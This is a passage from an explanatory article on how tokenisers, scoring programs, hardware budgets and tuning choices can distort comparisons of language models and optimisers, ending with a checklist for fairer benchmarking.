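|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 billion | 500 GB | 1.43 |
| Text | 80 billion | 400 GB | 1.14 |
| Compute | 70 billion | 350 GB | 1.00 |

B's model trains on 25 per cent more text than A's under the first rule and 13 per cent less under the last. If B's model does better at equal tokens, the extra text or compute may be the reason.

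Which quantity to hold equal depends on what is scarce. Someone building a model for a language with little written material should hold the text equal, and someone with a fixed number of processors should hold the compute equal. The drawback of equal text is that B's model makes a fifth fewer weight updates than A's if both use the same batch size in tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues held tokens equal for this reason, arguing that training length matters so much that equal text would leave some models under-trained or over-trained.

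The choice is easier when the tokenisers have the same vocabulary size. Each token then takes the same compute, so models trained on the same number of tokens also use the same compute and differ only in the amount of training text.

### Fourteen ready-made tokenisers

TokSuite's models have the same layers and starting weights, and they train on the same documents in the same order. Altıntaş and colleagues merged all fourteen vocabularies into one list and gave each entry fixed starting values, so a token such as "dog" starts with the same values in every model that has it.

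They tested the models on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Most of these are altered versions of easy questions such as "The capital of France is", with spelling mistakes, missing accents, text typed on the wrong keyboard or decorative Unicode letters. The main result is the relative drop in accuracy,

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on the originals}-\text{accuracy on the altered versions}}{\text{accuracy on the originals}}$$

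TokenMonster, a tokeniser with 32,000 entries built only from English text, had the smallest average drop, at 0.17. The other thirteen tokenisers had average drops between 0.22 and 0.27.

The measure favours weak models, because a model that starts near chance has little accuracy to lose. TokenMonster's model also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, 76 per cent, against 88 per cent for the one with Qwen-3's tokeniser. Multiplying out the averages gives roughly 63 per cent on altered questions for TokenMonster and 65 for Qwen-3, so the "more robust" model was probably not the better choice for messy text. When Altıntaş and colleagues ran the test on existing models from other developers, a small XGLM model had the smallest drop, 0.09, but it got only half of the original questions right.

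Retraining also moves the scores. The model with Llama's tokeniser had average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27 with three different seeds, so most of the differences among the thirteen are no larger than a new seed might produce. A few results on single kinds of alteration are far clearer. Decorative letters lowered accuracy by 0.51 to 0.61 with thirteen of the tokenisers and by 0.11 with XGLM's, which converts such letters to plain ones before the model sees them. (The price is that XGLM's tokeniser can't reproduce them.)

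To check whether unequal amounts of text explained the results, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on the same text.

| Tokeniser | Tokens needed for the same text | Accuracy on originals, equal tokens | Accuracy on originals, equal text | Drop, equal tokens | Drop, equal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 115 billion | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2 | 105 billion | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
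| Gemma-2 | 100 billion | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Comma | 170 billion | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

They concluded that the amount of text does not determine robustness, and the drops are consistent with that. But the order by accuracy changed completely. Qwen-3 went from first to joint last, even though its model had trained on 10 per cent more tokens than before. Extra training is unlikely to explain a seven-point loss, and each language has only 40 original questions, so a single answer is worth 2.5 points. Much of the reordering is therefore probably noise.

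They also report that all fourteen models reached similar bits per byte. However, they describe dividing the loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which does not give bits per byte because it ignores how much text each token covers. The similar curves are therefore weak evidence that the models predict text equally well.

Even a clear difference between models in TokSuite reflects several causes at once. Ready-made tokenisers differ in algorithm, vocabulary size, source text and treatment of digits and accents, and models trained on the same number of tokens also differ in how much text they see and how many weights they have. The comparison helps a developer choose a ready-made tokeniser, but it is much less useful for explaining why one did better.

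### Custom tokenisers with one vocabulary size

*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) used 46 tokenisers, 44 of them built for the study and the other two taken from Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo. Nearly all had about 128,000 entries, so the models had practically the same number of weights, 1.27 billion, almost half of them for the vocabulary. Each main model trained on about 9.2 billion tokens drawn from the same documents. The amount of text in those tokens still varied, but many of the custom tokenisers differed in only one respect, such as the algorithm, the rules for splitting text beforehand or the languages in the data used to build the vocabulary.

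Meister also measured the noise by retraining five configurations three or four times each. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.00109 bits per byte on held-out text, so two single runs should differ by about 0.003 before a reader takes the gap seriously. The best 20 results ran from 0.7116 to 0.7185, so first and twentieth place are distinguishable, but most neighbours are not. Counting repeated values, there were 22 gaps between neighbours among the 20 lowest distinct values, and 19 of those gaps were smaller than one standard deviation. On the programming benchmark MBPP, every gap between neighbours was smaller than the noise.

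A tokeniser built from English and five other widely used languages had one of the lowest scores in the study, 0.7127, on held-out text that was mostly English. On a test that weighted all 31 languages in the training data equally, it did worse than tokenisers built from all of them. But on 215 languages, most of them new to both the tokeniser and the model, it had the lowest score of any tokeniser built with ordinary byte-pair encoding. Meister's explanation is that it cuts unfamiliar languages into very short pieces, for which the model makes cautious predictions, whereas a broader vocabulary produces longer pieces and more confident mistakes.

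Another apparent success resulted from an error in three tokenisers built from English text. They lacked 32 of the 256 possible byte values, including the one for the opening curly bracket, which is common in program code. The software silently deleted whatever it could not represent, so the models never had to predict it. Two of the three models had the lowest bits per byte on code in the main table. The third model's score rose from 0.371 to 0.399 bits per byte after Meister rebuilt the tokeniser with all the bytes and retrained the model. That difference of 0.028 is larger than the spread of the best 20 models on ordinary text, though the two measurements use different data.

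### How much of the advantage is extra text

Developers often choose tokenisers that produce few tokens. When training budgets are set in tokens, such a tokeniser lets the model train on more text, so it can perform better in a comparison without making the text any easier to learn. von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, measured how much of one such advantage came from the extra text.

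One study trained 39 models with about 1.1 billion weights, each on one or two of five languages: English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Every tokeniser had about 64,000 entries. One was built from text in 419 languages, which left few entries for each, and another was built only from the five. The same number of training tokens covered 20 to 48 per cent more text with the five-language tokeniser than with the 419-language one, depending on the language. The five-language tokeniser also led to lower bits per byte.

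When von Rad and colleagues compared the models after equal amounts of text, those with the five-language tokeniser kept most of their lead. It fell from 0.021 to 0.017 bits per byte for English and from 0.034 to 0.028 for Arabic, so the extra text accounted for only about a fifth of the lead. Comparing at equal text put these models at a disadvantage, because they needed 17 to 32 per cent fewer tokens for the same text and so had received fewer weight updates. With equal vocabularies, they had also used 17 to 32 per cent less compute.

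Each configuration had only one run. The remaining leads are more than ten times the seed noise that Meister measured, which is reassuring, but that measurement used other models and text. The 419-language tokeniser is an extreme comparison for a model that needs one or two languages, and the effect may be smaller between two sensible choices of tokeniser.

In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) tested smaller changes. They extended the TokEval experiments to 54 tokenisers and 123 models, and picked out 25 pairs that each differed in one design choice. In 18 pairs, the average bits per byte over 31 languages differed by more than it normally would between two runs of the same model. Restricting the tokeniser's source text to English had the largest effect, raising the average by 0.0386 bits per byte. When they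 retrained the models on equal amounts of text, one of the 25 comparisons reversed.

Training on equal numbers of tokens therefore rarely produced a false winner in these pairs, but it distorted the study of why some tokenisers do better. Before any adjustment, models whose tokenisers packed more text into each token had significantly lower bits per byte. Meister and colleagues then adjusted for how much text each model was trained on, estimating the adjustment in four ways, and the relationship stayed significant in only one. They suspect that part of the advantage earlier studies attributed to compression came from extra training text.

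The amount of text used in training is hard to control. The training software filled each sequence with documents and discarded whatever did not fit, which came to between 30 and 44 per cent of the text, depending on the tokeniser. The share discarded also varied by language. With the English-only tokeniser, Tamil's share of the text used in training was 41 per cent below its share of the documents supplied. Two models given the same files but different tokenisers could therefore be trained on noticeably different mixtures of languages.

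The number of passes over the training data can also change how much a tokeniser appears to harm a model. Meister and colleagues built a tokeniser that gave the most vocabulary space to the languages with the least training text. It raised the loss on Tamil, the language it favoured most, by 0.267 bits per byte when models were trained on the data for two or three passes, and by 0.14 when they were trained on a larger collection for one pass. Tamil's many new tokens probably appeared too rarely for the model to learn them.

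The best tokeniser also depends on the language. In all 31 languages, the differences between tokenisers were larger than the seed noise, but the rankings for two languages agreed, on average, on only about 71 per cent of tokeniser pairs. Sixteen of the 54 tokenisers came first in at least one language.

### One sentence, several BLEU scores

Cutting text into pieces matters again when researchers score finished output. To count the matching word sequences for BLEU, the scoring program has to decide what a word is. For a single sentence, the score is

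$$\text{BLEU}=100\times P\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of word pairs, and so on. P is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. In that case it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output.

Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the long-term plan on Monday." and a system writes "proposal" instead of "plan". If the tokeniser splits only at spaces, the output has eight tokens. The matches for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens are 7 of 8, 5 of 7, 3 of 6 and 2 of 5, which gives a BLEU score of 59.5. If the tokeniser also separates the full stop and the hyphen, the same output has eleven tokens. The matches are then 10 of 11, 8 of 10, 6 of 9 and 4 of 8, and the score rises to 70.2 because the one wrong word affects a smaller share of the sequences.

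| How the program cuts the text | System 1: "long-term proposal" | System 2: "long term plan" |
|---|---|---|
| At spaces only | 59.5 | 43.2 |
| Full stop separate | 59.7 | 52.5 |
| Hyphen separate as well | 70.2 | 71.1 |
| "commit-tee" and "reject-ed" cut in two as well | 76.1 | 76.8 |

System 1 scores higher in the first two rows and system 2 in the last two, so the rule for splitting text can change the ranking even when both systems are scored with the same rule. The last row simulates scoring a model's own tokens without first joining them into words. With this method, two models with different tokenisers could get different scores for an identical translation.

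ROUGE, the usual overlap score for summaries, has the same weakness because its common versions count matching words, matching word pairs or the longest shared sequence of words. For system 1, the share of matching word pairs is 71 per cent if the program splits the text at spaces and 80 per cent if it separates the punctuation. Some ROUGE programs also strip word endings before matching, so "plans" matches "planned".

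### Scores copied between papers

The effect is much smaller over a whole test set than in one sentence, but still large enough to matter. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found differences of up to 1.8 points between commonly used ways of computing BLEU, mainly because research groups tokenised and normalised the reference translations differently. For comparison, Sennrich and Zhang's neural system beat the phrase-based one by 0.70 points on the smallest data set.

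Such differences do little harm when one group scores all the systems in a table with the same program, but they become a problem when researchers copy scores from earlier papers. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that this copying had become more common. Researchers often did not check that the scores were comparable or that the systems had used the same data. More and more papers also relied on BLEU differences alone, without a significance test or human evaluation.

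Non-autoregressive translation systems produce all the words of a translation at once to save time, and their developers try to show that they lose little quality compared with ordinary systems. Schmidt, Pires and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, found that inconsistent tokenisation had shifted published BLEU scores in this field by up to 1.7 points. They rescored several methods with one standard program.

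Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, reviewed more than 2,000 publications that used ROUGE and found that most left out settings needed to reproduce the scores. Many papers had used unofficial packages with programming errors that produced incorrect scores. Because authors rarely named the package they used, readers usually could not tell which published scores were affected.

The habits these audits describe have since changed, at least in translation. Post's paper came with SacreBLEU, a program that takes ordinary text, splits the output and the reference by the same built-in rules, and prints a short code recording the settings. Translation researchers now routinely use it, and often report COMET alongside BLEU. COMET applies its own tokeniser to every system's text, so a system's tokeniser can affect the score only through the words the system produces. SacreBLEU still offers several sets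 of splitting rules, because Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words. Two of its scores are therefore comparable only if the settings in their codes match.

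## Hardware budgets and the batch sizes they impose

Two research groups can use the same text, tokeniser and tuning procedure and still rank two models differently because one group has faster computers. Hardware limits which models and batches fit in memory, how much text a model can process in the time available, and how many tuning trials a group can run.

### Equal tokens, equal time and equal compute

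Suppose two models have these development losses after reading T billion tokens:

$$A(T)=2.0+\frac{0.3}{T}\qquad\qquad B(T)=1.9+\frac{0.3}{T}$$

B's loss is always 0.1 lower than A's after equal numbers of tokens. But if B runs at half A's speed, it trains on only T/2 billion tokens while A trains on T billion, so B's loss is 1.9 + 0.6/T.

| Tokens A has read | A's loss | B's loss, equal tokens | B's loss, equal time |
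|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.30 | 2.20 | 2.50 |
| 2 billion | 2.15 | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| 3 billion | 2.10 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| 8 billion | 2.04 | 1.94 | 1.98 |

When A and B train for the same amount of time, A leads until it has trained on 3 billion tokens, and B leads after that. A group whose computer can train A on 2 billion tokens overnight will find A better, while a group with a computer four times as fast will train A on 8 billion tokens in the same night and find B better.

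The relative speed of two models can also change from one machine to another. If B runs at a fraction s of A's speed, B catches up when A has read 3(1/s − 1) billion tokens. On a processor that suits B better, with s = 0.8, B catches up when A has read only 0.75 billion tokens.

Comparing the models at equal compute can give the same winner as comparing them at equal time or at equal tokens, depending on why B is slow. If B needs twice as many calculations per token, equal compute gives the same winner as equal time. If B needs the same number of calculations but spends half its time moving numbers in and out of memory, equal compute means equal tokens, and B wins from the start. Better software could remove the memory delay but not the extra calculations.

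A slow model also gets fewer tuning trials from the same number of processor-hours.

### Memory, processors and noise

During training with AdamW, the standard optimiser, a processor has to store four numbers for each weight. These are the weight itself, the slope of the loss for that weight, and two running averages, one of recent slopes and one of their squares. At four bytes per number, that makes 16 bytes per weight, or 19.2 gigabytes for a model with 1.2 billion weights. On a 40-gigabyte processor, about half the memory is left for the intermediate results of the current batch, which take more space as the batch grows. Lion, an optimiser that keeps only one average, would need 14.4 gigabytes and so leave room for a larger batch.

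A researcher can get around the limit on batch size with gradient accumulation, which splits a batch into pieces, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once at the end. The update is the same apart from rounding, but it takes longer because the hardware processes the pieces one after another.

Having many processors, by contrast, is a reason to use large batches. The software divides each batch among the processors, so with 128 processors, a small batch leaves each one with too little to do. A group with one processor can use small batches without this waste.

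Batch size affects training because the gradient computed from a batch is only an estimate of the gradient over all the training data. If the batch contains b independent examples and the gradient from one example has variance σ², the average has variance σ²/b. Making the batch eight times as large cuts this variance to an eighth, but the same amount of text then gives an eighth as many updates.

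The batch size a hardware budget imposes can favour one optimiser over another. Suppose noise adds 0.08 to the loss with small batches and 0.01 with large ones. Optimiser X halves this added loss. Optimiser Y doesn't reduce the noise but steps in better directions, which lowers the loss by 0.02 at either batch size. X is better with small batches, where it lowers the loss by 0.04, but Y is better with large ones, where X lowers it by only 0.005.

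### Eleven optimisers on 128 chips

Two large benchmarks of optimisers for training language models from scratch produced different rankings, and hardware is one proposed explanation. The first, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026), originally appeared in 2025. Papers on new optimisers had reported training models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, and a few had claimed more, yet most developers of large models still used AdamW.

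AdamW changes each weight w separately:

$$w_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\frac{\eta\,m}{\epsilon+\sqrt{v}}$$

Here η is the learning rate, m is the average of recent slopes, v is the average of their squares, λ is the weight decay, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Muon, one of the challengers, instead treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix of slopes can be broken down into separate directions, each with its own strength, and Muon sets all the strengths to about one so that a few strong directions do not dominate the update. Soap and Kron also process whole matrices.

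Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They trained on one to eight times the amount of text that Hoffmann's team had recommended, which was roughly 20 tokens per weight. For the three smaller sizes, they tuned one hyperparameter at a time, keeping a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change helped. They tuned every hyperparameter this way in six combinations of model size and amount of training text. In six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale.

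Full tuning at 1.2 billion weights would have taken too much compute, so they fitted formulas to the results from smaller models and used the predicted settings. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search at the shortest length, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's losses and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would have needed to match the other optimiser's loss. If the other optimiser used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would have needed 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

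The highest speedup from any optimiser was about 1.4, and for models with 1.2 billion weights it was about 1.1. At the longest training length, models of that size also scored about the same on ten benchmarks, averaging 67.15 per cent with AdamW and 66.98 per cent with Muon.

Much of the gap between these figures and the published ones probably comes from a weak baseline. Several earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. When Wen and colleagues tuned only that learning rate for a model with 100 million weights, AdamW became up to twice as fast. A new optimiser with a well-chosen learning rate could therefore have appeared up to twice as fast as AdamW even if it was no faster.

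Giving every optimiser the same settings would not have solved this, because Lion did best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. Doubling Soap's best learning rate erased its lead over the optimiser Mars. The ranking could also flip while the learning rate was decaying, so comparisons at intermediate checkpoints were unreliable, as with other unfinished schedules.

The speedups are measured in tokens rather than training time. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which good software kept matrix-based optimisers' extra computation per step below 10 per cent. If each step takes 10 per cent longer, a token speedup of 1.4 becomes a time speedup of about 1.27, and one of 1.1 disappears.

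### A second benchmark with another winner

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested a partly different set of optimisers at about the same time. They trained around 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 processor-hours. Most were Transformers with 124 million to 720 million weights, and batch sizes ranged from 16,000 to 2 million tokens.

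For a model with 720 million weights, trained with batches of a million tokens, MARS and AdEMAMix were well ahead of the other optimisers. MARS corrects each gradient to reduce its noise, and AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW. Muon came behind both, although it had beaten MARS in Wen and colleagues' benchmark.

| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
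|---|---|---|
| Smallest batch | about 400,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
| Largest model | 1.2 billion weights | 720 million weights |
| Text per training example | 4,096 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Retuning for longer runs | yes, up to 520 million weights | mostly no |
| Tested AdEMAMix | no | yes |
| Leading optimisers | Muon, Soap, Kron | AdEMAMix, MARS |

The two benchmarks contradict each other less than their rankings suggest, because Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix. The results conflict directly on MARS and Muon.

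Wen and colleagues found that Soap's advantage over AdamW grew with the amount of training text. By contrast, Semenov and colleagues found that at 720 million weights, Soap led in short runs but AdamW overtook it in longer ones.

### Whether batch size explains the disagreement

Wen and colleagues attributed most of the conflict to differences in batch size, which they attributed to hardware. They had used 128 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, which together were about as powerful as 12 Nvidia H100s. Such a system works efficiently only with batches of at least 400,000 tokens. The other team appeared to have used one to eight H100s, on which smaller batches are practical. It had done its most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens.

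Semenov and colleagues tuned their smallest models on 2.1 billion tokens, which took 128,000 updates with the smaller batch. Wen and colleagues trained their smallest model on about 2.6 billion tokens in its shortest runs, which took at most 6,500 updates. Wen and colleagues say MARS and AdEMAMix did well in Semenov and colleagues' benchmark because both optimisers suppress noise, which is greater with small batches.

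Semenov and colleagues' own results do not fit this explanation, although batch size clearly affected the rankings. MARS did badly with batches of 16,000 tokens and improved as the batches grew, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. It reached second place at 262,000 tokens and stayed there in the 720-million-weight runs with batches of a million tokens. AdEMAMix led with both small and large batches. A version of Muon was the best optimiser in the shortest runs with the smallest batches, where Muon should have been weak.

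The second part of their explanation, about learning rates, has better support. For models with 520 million weights, Wen and colleagues found the best rates between 0.004 and 0.008. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 for their largest models, partly carrying over values from smaller ones. When they tested five learning rates on a model with 124 million weights, Soap and the better version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest rate tried, so their best rates may have been higher. MARS scored almost the same at every rate, so it would have been hurt less if the highest rate tested was too low.

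Results also depend on the version of Muon. The basic version applies no weight decay to the matrices it trains. Semenov and colleagues found that D-Muon, which adds weight decay, performed much better than the basic version at every model size they tested, although it still did worse than MARS and AdEMAMix at 720 million parameters. However, D-Muon uses one learning rate for the whole model, and Wen and colleagues got better results from Muon by tuning separate rates for the matrices and the token embeddings.

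The conflict is therefore due more to too low a learning rate for the matrix-based optimisers than to batch size, though neither team tested this by running the other's settings. Limited hardware still contributed, because a group with more compute could have retuned every optimiser at the largest batch size instead of carrying settings over.

Other inherited settings can also reverse a ranking. Semenov and colleagues trained models with 583 million weights on batches of two million tokens, to match an earlier paper in which Soap had beaten AdamW. Soap won again when they used the learning-rate decay, weight decay and extra loss term common in popular software, but AdamW won when they used their own settings.

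### Hyperball and the shrinking speedup

If Muon's speedup kept shrinking as models grew, it would be of little use for the largest ones. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would be slightly behind AdamW at seven billion weights. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the speedup shrank because of Muon itself or the weight decay used with it.

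In a modern Transformer, normalisation removes most of the effect of multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant, so the matrix's direction matters much more than its size. Size still affects training, because a step of fixed length changes the direction of a large matrix less than that of a small one. Weight decay keeps matrices from growing and so indirectly controls how fast their direction changes.

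Their method, Hyperball, sets this directly. It fixes the size of each matrix at its starting value R and makes every step the same length relative to it:

$$W_{t+1}=R\cdot\mathrm{norm}\bigl(W_t-\eta R\cdot\mathrm{norm}(u_t)\bigr)$$

Here u is the update produced by Muon or another optimiser, and norm(·) rescales a matrix to size one. Each step moves the matrix by ηR and then returns it to size R, so the matrix's weight decay no longer needs tuning.

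At 1.2 billion weights, Muon with ordinary weight decay again gave a speedup of about 10 per cent over AdamW. With Hyperball, the speedup was 20 to 30 per cent and grew with the length of training. The weight decay therefore at least partly caused the shrinking speedup in the first benchmark. Runs with Hyperball began slightly worse and overtook the others only as the learning rate decayed, so a comparison that ended early would not have shown the benefit.

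Hyperball also reduces how much tuning a new model size requires. As the team made models wider or deeper, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with a factor of two to four with weight decay. A factor of about 1.4 was one step on the team's grid of learning rates.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. An eight-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and Hyperball reached a final loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW, but the team chose the settings for both runs by hand. The lower loss could reflect the same kind of unequal tuning that had made earlier speedups look too large.

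### The NanoGPT speedrun

Some researchers remove hardware differences by having everyone use the same kind of machine. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text using eight H100s. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over that period.

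When a comparison fixes the target loss instead of the training time, the choice of target can still decide the winner. In the invented case with models A and B, A reaches a loss of 2.15 first, B reaches 2.05 first, and A never gets below 2.00. A target of 3.28 similarly favours whatever gets a small model to that loss quickly. Semenov and colleagues warn that optimisers that do well in such short contests may not be the best for longer training.

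A contestant can save time by needing fewer tokens or by processing them faster. An early version, described in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, reached the target after 2.67 billion tokens, while the standard training program had not reached it after 10 billion. Other records came from newer software. METR notes that switching to a newly released attention library made training 30 per cent faster, and that upgrading PyTorch, the underlying machine-learning software, was enough to set another record.

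Some of these gains depend on the type of processor. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists a final layer that calculates with eight-bit floating-point numbers among the techniques in use by July 2025. H100s have circuits for such calculations, but the older A100s do not, so the same program could rank differently on A100s.

The contest has nevertheless produced ideas that work elsewhere. Muon was new when it set the third record, and developers later used it for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. METR cautions that other tricks may help only at this scale.

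A separate track takes speed out of the comparison by fixing the model and data and counting updates instead of minutes. Wen, Dang and colleagues reported results from this track for Hyperball:

| Optimiser | Updates | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5,625 | 3.2790 |
| AdamW with Hyperball | 4,875 | 3.2741 |
| Muon | 3,325 | 3.2790 |
| Muon with Hyperball | 3,325 | 3.2782 |

Hyperball helped AdamW considerably, but it lowered Muon's loss by only 0.0008. The AdamW baseline is a single run, while the Muon baseline was tuned, so some of AdamW's improvement may come from having a weaker baseline. This difference in tuning may also exaggerate Muon's lead over AdamW. Muon needed 41 per cent fewer updates than AdamW, which would be a speedup of 1.7 times, more than Wen and colleagues found against a carefully tuned AdamW at any model size.

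### Five minutes per experiment

Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has an AI agent improve a small language model by running one experiment after another. According to an analyst cited in Fortune (2026), it has three components: one file that the agent may change, one score to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. The limit is five minutes of training, so the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

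Because every model trains for the same five minutes, a small model can be compared directly with a large one, but only on the same computer. On a faster machine, each model trains on more text in that time, so the agent is in effect solving a different problem. Karpathy accepted this disadvantage because the aim was to find the best model for the user's own machine.

*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) measured how strongly training time limits affect results, using a training program derived from autoresearch. The study varied five settings on an A100 and measured bits per byte. Doubling the batch from 262,144 to 524,288 tokens worsened the score by 0.185 after two minutes, 0.082 after five and 0.035 after ten. The two-minute figure comes from a single run of each recipe, and the others come from five runs of each. Making the model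 deeper also hurt less as the time limit increased, with penalties of 0.111, 0.057 and 0.018.

The larger batch did so badly because it allowed fewer updates. *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (Chavarro Polania, 2026), a follow-up with the same program, reports how many tokens different models processed in two minutes. A model with 39.8 million weights processed 28.8 million tokens, which is only about 110 updates at the smaller batch size and would be about 55 at the larger. A model with 11.5 million weights processed 82.4 million tokens, four times as many as one with 50.3 million weights.

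### The same recipes on two machines

The first of these studies also ran four recipes on a second machine, with an L40S processor and Linux instead of an A100 and Windows. The table shows the recipes' ranks by average bits per byte.

| Recipe | A100, 10 minutes | L40S, 10 minutes | A100, 60 minutes | L40S, 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best from the first experiments | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Best from step-by-step search | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
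| Deeper model | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Control, expected to do badly | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The best recipe on the A100 after ten minutes was the worst on the L40S. The deeper model led on both machines after 1, 12 and 24 hours. But even after 24 hours, the control beat the recipe from the step-by-step search on the L40S and lost to it on the A100. The L40S results were close, at 0.952 against 0.955 with two runs each.

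A uniform slowdown on the L40S would not explain the difference, because the L40S would then go through the same rankings as the A100, only later. The control was last on the A100 at every time tested and never last on the L40S. Some recipes may have slowed down more than others, as with models A and B. The Windows version of the software also used a substitute method for attention and left out a step that compiles the program into faster code. Because the processor, operating system and software all changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

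The follow-up study repeated the comparison with twelve recipes. After five minutes, the best recipe on the A100 ranked fourth on the L40S, and the best on the L40S ranked fifth on the A100. The rank correlation between the two machines, calculated from the published ranks, is about 0.18. Each recipe had just one run per machine at that stage, so some of the disagreement is due to chance.

Chavarro Polania ran nine of the recipes for ten minutes with a second seed. The recipe with the best average score came last of the three finalists after 12 hours, and the one that won had ranked fourth after ten minutes. The winner came first with both seeds on both machines, but it was also the largest finalist, and large models tend to benefit most from longer training.

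### Reruns with the same seed

A second run with the same recipe and seed can give a different score. One reason is that rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Processors add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software, and the resulting small differences can grow over thousands of updates.

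A time limit adds another source of variation, because a computer that is briefly busy with something else completes fewer updates.

Chavarro Polania ran six recipes twice on the A100, each time for ten minutes with a fixed seed, and the standard deviation between the two runs of each recipe was 0.0001 to 0.0007 bits per byte. For the best recipe, the standard deviation over five seeds was about 0.0025. Moving the deeper model from the A100 to the L40S worsened its average score by 0.051 after ten minutes, 0.029 after an hour and 0.007 after a day.

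Programs that implement the same optimiser can differ by more than rounding errors. Semenov and colleagues found that popular versions of Signum, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, add the weight decay before taking the sign. The weight decay can then reverse the direction of an update instead of slightly shrinking the weight. Someone who tests Signum with one of these versions may blame the optimiser for a fault in the program.

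A software fault can also weaken the baseline. The paper that introduced Sophia, another optimiser, reported a twofold speedup over AdamW with a properly tuned learning rate. But according to Wen and colleagues, the paper's software did not fully shuffle the training text, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With properly shuffled text, they found no significant speedup from Sophia for models with fewer than 500 million weights.

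Such faults can survive even when many people work on the same code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the compiled program silently ignored the setting for attention window size. METR reports that human contestants missed this for months before an AI agent found it.

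## Practices that make comparisons fairer

Most of the wrong rankings so far came from a choice that suited one model better than the other. Researchers cannot avoid every such choice, but they can make most of them before they know which model is ahead and publish enough detail for readers to check the rest.

### The procedure

1. Write down the question. A researcher may want to know which model can reach the best score, which does best at a given cost, or which does best without tuning (the case for a shared recipe). The answers can differ, so two groups that asked different questions may not have contradicted each other.
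2. List what is under test and what each model needs retuned. The training data, test questions and scoring program normally stay the same. The learning rate nearly always needs retuning, and weight decay and the number of epochs often do. This keeps the baseline from running on settings that suit only its rival.
3. Fix the budget, the search ranges and the selection rule before the first run. The rule covers which checkpoint to keep and which score decides, including a suitable likelihood measure if the tokenisers differ. Otherwise it is easy to stop searching once the favoured model is ahead.
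4. Widen any range whose best value lies at its edge, for every model. This prevents a badly placed range from making a model look weak.
5. Let every learning-rate schedule finish, so that no model carries extra loss that the decay would have removed.
6. Choose settings on the development set and report scores on the test set. This removes the part of the winning score that comes from a lucky fit with the development data.
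7. Retrain each chosen configuration with several new seeds. The run that won the search should not count towards the average, because the researcher picked it for its high score.
8. Report the cost and score of every trial. Readers can then draw tuning curves and see which model would have won with less tuning.

Researchers can fix hyperparameter ranges in advance and still widen them later if they also fix the rule for widening and reserve some trials for it. Without that reserve, the extra trials can easily go to the model the researchers hope will win.

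### Three meanings of a fair budget

"The same tuning budget" can mean the same number of trials, the same compute, or a search that continues until each model's score stops improving. Here are three invented models, each with some settings that work well and others that work badly.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per trial | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Share of settings that work well | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
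| Score with good settings | 30 | 31 | 33 |
| Score with bad settings | 24 | 27 | 20 |
| Expected best, four trials each | 29.6 | **30.8** | 24.5 |
| Expected best, eight hours each | **30.0** | 29.0 | 24.5 |
| Best after unlimited tuning | 30 | 31 | **33** |

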